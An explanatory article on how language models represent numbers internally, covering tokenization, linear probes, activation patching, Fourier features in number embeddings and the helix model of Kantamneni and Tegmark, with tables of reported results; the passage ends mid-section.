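# How language models represent numbers: Fourier features, helices, digits and magnitude

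## How does a language model take in a number, and how can one look inside?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. Its behaviour comes from billions of adjustable values, called parameters, which training sets. No programmer defines numbers for it, yet many such models complete "37 + 48 =" with 85. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, got 98.0% right, and the older GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B got 80.5% and 77.2%.

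A model that does this must hold 37 and 48 in some internal form. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a network's internals to work out how it produces its output, have found several such forms. Some repeat at fixed intervals along the number line, some encode individual decimal digits, and some grow with the size of the number. Following one small sum through a model can help show where these forms occur.

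### Cutting the text

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with its index in a fixed vocabulary. The index does not encode a number's value. In Llama 3, for example, "9" has index 24 and "10" has index 605 (Cacioli, 2026, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*). The model learns from text whatever it represents about the size or parity of ten.

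Tokenizers differ in where they split text. Most use byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes. The algorithm starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. Because it chooses pairs by frequency alone, it splits numbers haphazardly, even numbers of the same length. The paper gives an example from GPT-3, where 710 has its own token but 711 does not.

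Later tokenizers split numbers by fixed rules. The first two generations of Llama read each digit as one token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. *Number Cookbook* (2024) calls these schemes one-digit and three-digit tokenizers, and calls the older kind mixed. Both newer schemes are still in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Qwen among the one-digit models, and the newer Llama versions and OpenAI's latest open models among those with three-digit tokens. The choice affects how accurately a model calculates, especially with long numbers.

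Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, give the limit for GPT-2-XL, an early model from OpenAI with about 1.5 billion parameters. Here it stands beside the other models that matter most for research on numbers:

| Model | Whole numbers that take one token | Number tokens in "37 + 48 =" | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 0 to 520 | 37, 48 | Zhou and colleagues |
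| GPT-J | 0 to 361 (with a space in front) | 37, 48 | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0 to 557 | 37, 48 | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0 to 999 | 37, 48 | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 to 9 | 3, 7, 4, 8 | Cacioli |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 to 9 | 3, 7, 4, 8 | Cacioli |

The upper four rows are convenient for researchers because each small number has one place in the model where they can look for it. In Gemma and Qwen, no single token stands for 37, so the model's layers must build any representation of thirty-seven from a 3 and a 7.

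### From tokens to an answer

The network's first step is a lookup. Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a vector (a list of values) that training has fixed, and the model fetches the ones for "37", "+", "48" and "=". The vector then travels through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed the now standard way to picture this. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output back in. For layer $l$:

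$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layer. The difference between attention heads and MLP layers matters for arithmetic. An attention head reads information from the stream at one position and writes it into the stream at another, while an MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately.

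Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the stream at "37" is the same in "37 + 48 =" and "37 + 12 =". The model can first combine the two addends at "48", and it must have the answer ready at "=". In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carries both numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them there, and layers 19 to 27 turn the result into an output.

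That output is a list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model gets them by multiplying the final vector at the last position by an output matrix, and then converts them into probabilities, giving token $i$ with logit $z_i$ the probability $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so if "85" has a logit 2 above that of "84", it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. A model with one-digit tokens needs two passes for the answer, the first for "8" and the second, with that "8" appended to the text, for "5". It therefore has to determine the tens digit, including any carry, before it writes the units digit.

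### Reading the vectors

Anyone who runs an open model can print these vectors, but several thousand values for "37" mean little to a human reader. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools into those that observe an internal state and those that intervene on it. Principal component analysis, linear probes and the logit lens belong to the first group.

Principal component analysis is the oldest of these. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace its use on the internal states of language networks back to Elman, who in 1991 tracked a small network's state word by word through a sentence. The residual stream for each number from 0 to 99 at one layer gives 100 points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The method finds the direction along which these points spread most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to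 the first, and so on. Two or three of these directions, called components, are often enough for a plot. In GPT-J, after the first layer, the numbers 0 to 99 lie nearly in order along the first component. But the method ranks directions only by spread, and a direction with little spread can still determine the model's answer.

A linear probe looks for a property the researcher chooses in advance. To find out whether a vector $h$ contains the parity of a number, the researcher fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for even numbers and negative for odd ones. The researcher then has to test the probe on numbers left out of the fitting, because with 100 numbers and thousands of dimensions, a probe can almost always match any labels, even random ones, on the numbers it was fitted to.

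According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers usually justify using a linear probe by saying that it reveals features the network itself uses, whereas a more complex probe may infer things the network never does. This reasoning has some merit because the network's own layers also read the residual stream through linear maps, as Elhage and colleagues stress, so a later layer could pick out whatever a linear probe can.

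A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested whether presence implies use, with artificial data, and found that networks encode properties incidentally. Probes recovered a property well above chance even when its values were random noise with respect to the task. Unused information is likely to persist in the residual stream, since whatever a layer writes there stays until another layer removes it. The oddness of 37 might remain from the embedding to the last layer without any component using it. Cacioli cites a similar case from earlier work on numbers, in which a geometry of numerical size was present at every layer but interventions changed the output only when they targeted early ones.

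The logit lens needs no fitting. It applies the model's own output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits the idea to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Zhou and colleagues tried it on a GPT-2-XL that they had fine-tuned on addition. Between layers 20 and 30 of its 48, the lens seldom showed the right sum but often showed a number within 10 of it, which suggests that the model first approximates the answer and then refines it. But Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information later layers depend on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

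### Changing the vectors

Researchers have to change a model's internal vectors to learn which information it uses. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy an internal vector from the first run into the second. For example, the first prompt might be "37 + 48 =" and the second "32 + 48 =", with correct answers 85 and 80. They store the residual stream at "37" in the first run, then use it to replace the residual stream at "32" in the second. If the output moves from 80 towards 85, the stored vector carried the difference between the two prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark measure the effect as the logit of the first prompt's answer in the patched run minus its logit in the unpatched second run, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. They also replace the stored vector with one computed from a simple geometric formula. If this works about as well, the formula captures the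 information that the later layers use.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Since 37 and 32 share their tens digit, patching between these prompts would miss a component that handles only tens, no matter how much the sum depends on it. Copying a vector from the run with the wanted answer into the other run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. For example, if the second prompt were "12 + 21 =", restoring the vector for 37 alone would at best give 58, and a researcher who watched only the logit of 85 might conclude that the vector was unimportant.

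Ablation is a blunter method, which removes part of the model and measures what the model then does worse. Researchers may replace a component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda think the average is slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both replacements can push the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use. Ablation can also make important parts look minor, because other heads sometimes take over much of the work of a head that has been removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which the other heads made up for about 70% of what was lost.

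Zhou and colleagues use a more selective kind of ablation, which removes only the part of a layer's output that varies across numbers at chosen frequencies.

### Period, frequency and the discrete Fourier transform

A pattern over the whole numbers $n$ has period $T$ if it repeats every $T$ steps, and its frequency is $1/T$, the fraction of a cycle that each step covers. Parity has period 2 and frequency 1/2, and the last decimal digit has period 10 and frequency 1/10. The smoothest pattern with period $T$ is a wave such as $\cos(2\pi n/T)$.

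Write +1 for an even number and −1 for an odd one. From 0 to 9 this gives +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, which is exactly the wave $\cos(2\pi n/2)$ read off at whole numbers. The discrete Fourier transform finds such waves in any list of values. For a list $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ and each whole number $k$ up to $N/2$, it computes

$$A_k = \sum_{n} x_n \cos\frac{2\pi k n}{N}, \qquad B_k = \sum_{n} x_n \sin\frac{2\pi k n}{N}$$

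The index $k$ counts the complete cycles that fit into the list, so component $k$ has period $N/k$, and its strength is $\sqrt{A_k^2 + B_k^2}$. With ten numbers, the available periods are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. For the parity list at $k = 5$, every product is $(+1)(+1)$ or $(-1)(-1)$, so the products sum to 10. At every other $k$ they sum to zero, so component 5 alone represents parity.

Other lists need more. Mark 0 and 5 with a 1 and the remaining digits with a 0, and the transform returns a constant plus two equally strong waves, of periods 5 and 2.5:

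$$x_n = 0.2 + 0.4\cos\frac{2\pi n}{5} + 0.4\cos\frac{2\pi n}{2.5}$$

A period that is not a whole number, such as 2.5, can appear because adding a wave of that period to a smooth wave of period 5 makes a sharp mark on every fifth number. A plain ramp, 0, 1, 2 up to 9, spreads over all five periods, and the longest is the strongest. So a few tall peaks in a transform suggest repetition, and a broad rise towards long periods suggests steady growth.

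To apply this to a model, researchers line up the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each coordinate gives a list of values, one per number. They transform each list, then combine the strengths across coordinates. For GPT-2-XL's numbers up to 520, component $k$ has period $520/k$, so periods 2, 5 and 10 each match a component exactly. Kantamneni and Tegmark stopped one short of GPT-J's last single-token number, 361, because 360 has more divisors. With 361 values, a pattern of period 10 would complete 36.1 cycles, and its strength would spread over several neighbouring components.

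### A line, a circle and a helix

Steady growth forms a straight line, because each increase of 1 moves the vector the same distance in the same direction. On this line, 38 is one step from 37, and 47 is ten steps away. A repeating pattern forms a circle. The two coordinates of each point are the cosine and sine of the same angle, which for period 10 grows by 36 degrees with each number. The numbers 37, 47 and 137 therefore share one point, at 252 degrees, and the point for 32 is directly opposite. With period 2, the numbers fall on only two opposite points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

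Combining the line and the circle gives a helix, like a spiral staircase with ten steps per turn. On it, 47 is directly above 37, one full turn higher.

A helix can combine several circles of different periods with a single line, a shape Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix. On a circle of period 100, each number from 0 to 99 has its own position, but neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise can confuse them. On a circle of period 10, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, but 37 and 47 share a position. Together the two circles separate neighbours widely and also distinguish 37 from 47, and the residual stream has enough dimensions for both.

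## What periodic patterns do number embeddings contain?

Researchers have to examine a trained model to learn whether it represents numbers on a circle of period 10. The embeddings are a good place to look because the surrounding text has not yet changed the vectors there.

### Measuring the strength of each period

Zhou and colleagues applied the discrete Fourier transform to each coordinate of GPT-2-XL's embeddings for the numbers from 0 to 520. For each period, they combined the coordinates by squaring their strengths, adding the squares and taking the square root. They didn't add the coordinates directly because waves with the same period can cancel if they peak at different numbers, such as when one coordinate is highest at numbers ending in 0 and another at numbers ending in 5.

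The short periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stand out in the resulting spectrum. With 520 steps, these are components 260, 208, 104 and 52. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the same embeddings into ten clusters, the numbers grouped by size and by whether they were multiples of 10.

The peaks in their plot probably did not come from fine-tuning, although they had fine-tuned the plotted GPT-2-XL on addition. They found similar patterns in other pretrained models, and a GPT-2-XL that they trained only on addition, starting from random weights, had no such peaks.

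Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, repeated the measurement on newer models for the numbers 0 to 999, all of which take one token in Llama 3. With $N = 1000$ numbers, the power of component $k$ is

$$P_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\left(A_{k,j}^2 + B_{k,j}^2\right)$$

where $A_{k,j}$ and $B_{k,j}$ are the cosine and sine sums for coordinate $j$. They divide each value by the median over all frequencies, so that a model with long embedding vectors does not look more periodic than one with short ones. Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 appear in Llama 3, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and also in Mamba, a language model without attention heads.

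A peak in the spectrum does not determine the shape of the embeddings. If every coordinate were a multiple of $\cos(2\pi n/10)$, the spectrum would have a tall peak at period 10, but the embeddings would lie on a line segment instead of a circle, and 3 and 7 would share a point because their cosines are equal. Fu and colleagues also found models with strong peaks in which a linear probe could not recover a number's remainder modulo the period.

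### Why these periods appear together

The four periods in GPT-2-XL all relate to the last decimal digit. Any quantity that depends only on the last digit of $n$ repeats every ten steps, so each wave that makes it up must complete a whole number of cycles in ten steps. One to five cycles give the periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Higher cycle counts add no new patterns at whole numbers. For example, six cycles would give period 1.67, but at whole numbers this wave looks the same as the four-cycle one, since a step of 216 degrees forwards ends at the same place as a step of 144 degrees backwards.

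A count confirms that nothing is missing. A function of the last digit has ten free values, one per digit. The constant accounts for one of them, and each of the periods 10, 5, 3.33 and 2.5 accounts for two, a cosine and a sine. Period 2 accounts for the last, because its sine is zero at every whole number. For example, the function that is 1 for numbers ending in 7 and 0 for all others is

$$x_n = 0.1 + 0.2\sum_{k=1}^{4}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n-7)}{10} + 0.1\cos\frac{2\pi \cdot 5(n-7)}{10}$$

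At 37 every cosine equals 1, and the terms add up to 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1. At 38 the four cosines in the sum cancel, the last one equals −1, and the total is 0.

Fu and colleagues prove a matching result for embeddings. Averaging the vectors of the hundred numbers that end in each digit gives ten averages, whose spread around their common mean is proportional to the total power at the five periods. If that power is zero, the ten averages are identical and no linear probe can find the last digit better than by chance.

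The table shows where 37 falls on each circle:

| Period | Step per number | Position of 37 | Last digits at that position | Outlier in GPT-2-XL's embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36° | 252° | 7 | yes |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 2, 7 | yes |
| 3.33 | 108° | 36° | 7 | no |
| 2.5 | 144° | 288° | 2, 7 | yes |
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | yes |

The period-2 and period-5 components together determine a number's last digit, so the period-10 component isn't needed to find it. For 37, the period-2 component encodes that the number is odd, and the period-5 component encodes that it leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. The only last digits with that remainder are 2 and 7, and only 7 is odd.

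Period 2.5 repeats the information in period 5, but having both makes remainders mod 5 easier to tell apart. On a period-5 circle of radius 1, remainders 2 and 3 are neighbours, with a squared distance of 1.38, while 2 and 4 have a squared distance of 3.62. On a period-2.5 circle of the same radius, these distances are swapped. When the two circles are combined, every pair of different remainders has a squared distance of 5, so 2 is no easier to confuse with 3 than with 4.

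Period 3.33 is missing from the outliers that Zhou and colleagues report. If GPT-2-XL gave each last digit its own direction, at equal distances from the other nine, all five periods would have equal power. Instead, its embeddings seem to favour parity and the remainder after division by 5, plus a circle of period 10. The model loses little by lacking period 3.33. If we score each candidate digit by adding up the cosines of its angle to 37 on the four reported circles, all at equal strength, 7 scores 4 and its closest rivals, 5 and 9, score 0.81. Adding period 3.33 would raise 7 to 5 and lower the best rival to 0, which widens the margin but doesn't change the answer. The model can still produce this period. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication, waves with a period of about 3.3 were among the strongest in the logits that its last 15 layers contributed.

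The outliers do not include periods of 3 or 7. A number's last digit determines its remainder when divided by 5, but gives no information about its remainder when divided by 3 or 7.

### Recovering the exact number

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested whether an embedding identifies its number exactly, rather than only its last digit, which 37 and 47 share. They used models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, all of which have one token for each number from 0 to 999.

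An ordinary classifier with a thousand classes is useless here, because each model has only one embedding per number. If the researcher holds out 37 for testing, the classifier has never had an example of that class. Kadlčík and colleagues therefore described every number in advance. Each number $i$ gets a fixed list $s_i$ of sines and cosines of $i$ at many frequencies. The probe then scores how well an embedding $x$ matches it:

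$$\text{score}(i) = (W_{\text{out}}\, s_i)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

Training fits the two matrices, which map the list and the embedding into a shared 100-dimensional space. The probe outputs the number with the highest score. It can identify 37 without having been trained on its embedding, if that embedding follows the same wave pattern as the others.

They compared this sinusoidal probe with three others. Two are linear probes, one predicting the number and the other its logarithm, and both round the result to the nearest whole number. The third has the same structure as the sinusoidal probe but describes each number by its binary digits instead of waves. They split the 1,000 numbers into 20 parts of 50 and used each part once as a test set, with the probe choosing among all 1,000 numbers. As a control, they repeated the procedure on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the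 numbers. Accuracy fell to zero in both cases, so the probe cannot get the answers from its sines and cosines alone.

On real embeddings, the sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect in most models and consistently better than the other three. In Llama 3 1B it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, for an accuracy of 99.6%. Kadlčík and colleagues take this as evidence against earlier work that had found a linear encoding of size. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a linear probe must be accurate to within half a step on a scale of a thousand to name the exact number. A direction that tracks size only roughly would fail this test while still being useful to the model.

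OLMo 2 32B is the exception, as its embeddings show little wave-like pattern and the sinusoidal probe does poorly on them. Yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so accurate arithmetic on numbers below 1,000 evidently does not require clear wave patterns in the embeddings. The model's first layers may rebuild the numbers in another form.

Kadlčík and colleagues also asked whether models fail on the numbers that the probe misreads. They used addition problems with numbers from 1 to 499, and subtraction problems with numbers below 1,000 and positive answers.

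| Model | Wrong sums | Share of these with a misread number | Wrong differences | Share of these with a misread number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

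These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often a problem contains a misread number by chance, which can be calculated for Llama 3 1B. The only misread number in the addition range is 4, which occurs in about 0.4% of all problems but in 4.61% of those the model gets wrong, more than eleven times as often. In subtraction, the misread numbers 4, 977 and 999 occur in about 0.6% of all problems and in 0.39% of those the model gets wrong, so they are not overrepresented among the errors. The claim that imprecise embeddings explain a large part of the errors therefore holds at most for some models and tasks.

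A small intervention gives more direct evidence. Kadlčík and colleagues froze the probe for Llama 3 1B and adjusted the four misread embeddings until the probe decoded them correctly, without any training on arithmetic. On problems involving any of these numbers, the model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. They describe the scale of the experiment as anecdotal.

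### How alike are different models?

If the same periods appear in many models, their number embeddings may also have the same overall arrangement. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The paper first circulated in October 2025 as *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* and appeared under its present title at the ACL conference in 2026.

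Štefánik and colleagues measured how similar every number's embedding is to every other's within each model, then checked whether pairs that are similar in one model are also similar in another. They didn't compare embeddings coordinate by coordinate because the coordinates have no shared meaning across models, and models may have different numbers of them. For every pair of models, the agreement was higher for numbers than for 1,000 random word pieces that all the models share, although some of the Phi models agreed less well with the rest.

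They also ranked the frequencies in each model's embeddings by strength, and the 63 strongest were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the highest cutoff with perfect agreement, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, but random word pieces did not show this agreement. Only five of the roughly 500 available frequencies describe the last digit alone, so at least 58 of the shared ones must describe something else, such as the tens and hundreds or overall size.

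The word "universal" in the title needs qualification because Štefánik and colleagues tested only English-centred models with at most 30 billion parameters. Hardware limits led them to exclude larger models, including OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception. They note that Chinese and Japanese often group large numbers by ten thousands, so models trained mainly on those languages might differ.

### From the embedding through the layers

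Later layers could represent a number differently than the embedding does. To follow the number through those layers, Štefánik and colleagues built a stricter probe. In the earlier probe, the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ can mix many waves, and a mixture of enough waves can imitate almost any pattern. The new probe limits each of its internal features to one sine wave, and training sets only that wave's frequency, height and phase. If the probe works, the representation is close to a sum of a few waves.

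They also used numbers from recipes, dated legal documents, mathematical word problems and medical codes instead of bare sums, and the test numbers did not occur in the probe's training data. Across the layers of six models, both sinusoidal probes decoded the number with over 80% accuracy in all but two cases, and with over 90% in most. The weak results came mainly from the first and last layers, where the information is spread over many features, whereas the middle layers hold it in a small set of waves. This is consistent with the nearly perfect result on embeddings, which Kadlčík and colleagues obtained without any surrounding text.

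A probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked on most other layers, except the first and last. In all six models, a probe trained on all layers but one reached close to 100% accuracy on the layer left out, if that was an intermediate layer. Much of this consistency comes from the residual stream. Within the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, Štefánik and colleagues found that the output of the attention heads largely broke the wave pattern and that the MLP layers then restored most of it.

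Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on ordinary text. Many experiments on numbers use only templates such as "37 + 48 =", so their results may not apply to ordinary text.

### Are precise waves linked to correct answers?

Štefánik and colleagues argue that the precision of the wave pattern determines whether the model answers correctly. They trained probes to read the correct result of a calculation from the model's internal vectors before it answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, these probes found the correct result far more often when the model went on to answer correctly. In Llama 3 1B, the vectors from which the model produces its answer form cleaner waves for addition than for multiplication, where it makes more mistakes. Both observations are correlations, and harder problems could cause both the less precise waves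 and the wrong answers.

The probe sometimes finds the correct result when the model answers wrongly. In Llama 3.2 3B, it did so for 56.8% of the wrong subtractions, 26.3% of the wrong multiplications and 94.4% of the wrong divisions. These figures count a success if the probe is right at any layer, so it has many chances. The internal vectors also contain both operands, so a probe trained on correct results might do part of the calculation itself. The very high figure for division is a reason to suspect this, since the model answered only 5.9% of division problems correctly.

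For each of the 1,000 possible results, Štefánik and colleagues constructed a vector that the probe decodes as that number. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they blended its internal vector with the constructed vector for the right one. With the blend tuned for the best result at each layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors, depending on the layer. The layers after the intervention can therefore use a number in this form. But the researchers supplied the right answer, so the test does not show that imprecise waves caused the original mistakes.

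Removing layers avoids this problem because it doesn't give the model an answer. In Llama 3.2 3B, Štefánik and colleagues identified the layers after which the probe most often lost a correct result, and removed three for multiplication and three for division, one at a time. Accuracy improved in four of the six cases. Without layer 4, multiplication accuracy rose from 90.38% to 92.91%, and each of the three removals for division cut errors by 27% to 64%. They call the method extremely naive and doubt that it applies widely, because the probes found very few correct results in the lower layers.

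## What is the helix representation of numbers, and how well does it fit?

Kantamneni and Tegmark's generalized helix is a formula for a model's number vectors that combines one straight line with four circles. A spectrum only shows which periods occur in those vectors, whereas the formula gives researchers a vector they can put back into the model to check whether the model calculates with those periods.

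### The formula

At the token of a number $a$, just before layer $l$, the formula approximates the residual stream as

$$h_a^l \approx \text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

$B(a)$ is a list of nine values that depend only on the number $a$. $C$ is a matrix whose nine columns are directions in the residual stream, which has 4,096 coordinates in GPT-J. The vector for 37 is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by the matching entry of $B(37)$.

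The first entry of $B(37)$ is 37 itself. The other eight come in pairs, one pair per period:

| Period | Angle of 37 | Cosine entry | Sine entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 |
| 100 | 133.2° | −0.685 | 0.729 |

For 47, the six entries for periods 2, 5 and 10 stay the same. The first entry becomes 47, and the period-100 pair becomes −0.982 and 0.187.

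Since the period-2 sine is zero at every whole number, its column in $C$ never adds anything, and the formula has eight working parts.

### Fitting it to a model

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted $C$ separately at each layer. They reduced the vectors at the first addend's token to 100 principal components, used linear regression to find the 100-by-9 matrix that best predicts those components from $B(a)$, and then mapped the result back to the full residual stream. The reduction loses no information here. The stream at the first addend can't depend on the text that follows, so the numbers 0 to 99 give only 100 distinct vectors, which span at most 99 dimensions around their mean.

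The pseudo-inverse of the fitted matrix $C$ turns a vector from the model into estimates of the nine entries, which show where each number falls on each circle. After GPT-J's first layer, numbers with the same remainder modulo a circle's period lie close together on that circle. The columns of $C$ are mostly at right angles to one another, and those for long periods have larger norms than those for short periods.

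To test whether the curve also holds between the fitted numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a simpler helix, made of a line and the period-100 circle, to all numbers that do not end in 3. They then placed the held-out numbers (3, 13, ..., 93) on it. Each landed roughly where expected from its value; for example, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

These results are all for numbers below 100. In a principal component analysis of GPT-J's vectors for its single-token numbers up to 360, the first component rose steadily but jumped at 100, so the model seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different region of its vector space. In models of 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, Cacioli found a similar warping where numbers gain a digit, and notes that tokenization, character count and written form can all change there at once. In GPT-J the number of tokens can't be the cause, since 99 and 100 are each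 one token.

### Putting the fitted vector into the model

The helix could fit the activations well even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether it does, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the residual stream at a number's token with the vector the helix formula gives for a different number. For example, they put helix(37) at "32" in "32 + 48 =" and measured how much the logit of 85, the sum of 37 and 48, rose.

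They compared the helix with four alternatives. The real vector for 37 shows how much any substitute could be expected to achieve. The first nine principal components of that vector are the most obvious compact summary of it. A circles-only fit drops the line from the formula, and a polynomial fit replaces the waves with $a, a^2, \dots, a^9$. The table gives the average rise in the correct answer's logit in GPT-J, at the layer where each substitute worked best:

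| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

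On addition problems, the helix raises the answer's logit by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 rise from the real vector. Because logits are logarithmic, the gap is larger in relative probability. Compared with a token whose logit does not change, the helix makes the answer about 1,350 times as probable, and the real vector makes it about 4,190 times as probable.

The polynomial has as many terms as the helix and recovers 37%. A wave of period 10 changes direction 19 times between 0 and 99, whereas a polynomial of degree nine can change direction at most eight times, so it cannot follow the last digit. The helix also beats the principal components, although it has one fewer working direction. This is a fairly weak test, because principal component analysis picks directions by how widely the vectors spread along them, whether or not the model uses them. A stronger baseline would be a set of directions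 chosen for their effect on the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several controls on the addition result. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, it still beat the principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the vector for 37 might be labeled 82, patching with the fit had almost no effect on the answer. This shows that nine columns aren't flexible enough to match an arbitrary arrangement of a hundred points. The helix also worked for the second addend, and in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B the helix and circles-only fits beat the other substitutes for most sizes.

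They also removed only the helix's directions from the residual stream. Performance on addition fell about as much as when they removed the whole vector. Deleting nine random directions out of 4,096 would rarely do much harm, so this result is informative. But much of the variation between numbers lies along the helix's directions, and deleting other directions with as much variation might be nearly as harmful.

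The helix does worse than the principal components in three other tasks: integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. In integer division, the polynomial does as well as the helix. The result for x − a = 0 is the most informative because the answer is simply $a$. The model only has to copy a number it has just read, yet a helix vector for that number recovers only 68% of the effect of the real one. GPT-J must therefore hold information about a number that the helix formula leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark draw the same conclusion from the three tasks and limit their firm claim to addition.

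### Is there a period of 100?

The spectrum of GPT-J's vectors has clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The evidence for a period of 100 is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they are cautious about long periods, and included 100 partly because its component was large and partly because our numerals are in base 10.

The size of the period-100 component is poor evidence for a wave. The spectrum covers 360 numbers, in which a wave of period 100 completes 3.6 cycles, so it falls between the available periods of 90 and 120. As the first section showed, steady growth also produces strong components at long periods, and the jump at 100 would add more. Even at short periods, the spectrum depends on how many numbers it covers. The peak at period 2 is prominent with 360 numbers but disappears with 361, where an alternating pattern completes 180.5 cycles. There is other evidence for period 2, since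 it mattered in the patching and many of GPT-J's neurons respond to it.

On the range 0 to 99, a line and a wave of period 100 are also hard to tell apart. The correlation between $a$ and $\sin(2\pi a/100)$ is −0.78, so the sine alone accounts for 61% of the variation in a straight line. The shorter waves hardly overlap with the line. The fitted matrix for GPT-J has the same ambiguity, since its columns are nearly at right angles to each other except for those of the line and the period-100 sine. The model may have a single direction for size along which the numbers are unevenly spaced, with the regression needing both terms to describe it.

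Distances between numbers help to separate the two. In an ideal helix, the squared distance between two numbers that are $\delta$ apart is

$$d^2 = L^2\delta^2 + \sum_{T} 4r_T^2 \sin^2\frac{\pi\delta}{T}$$

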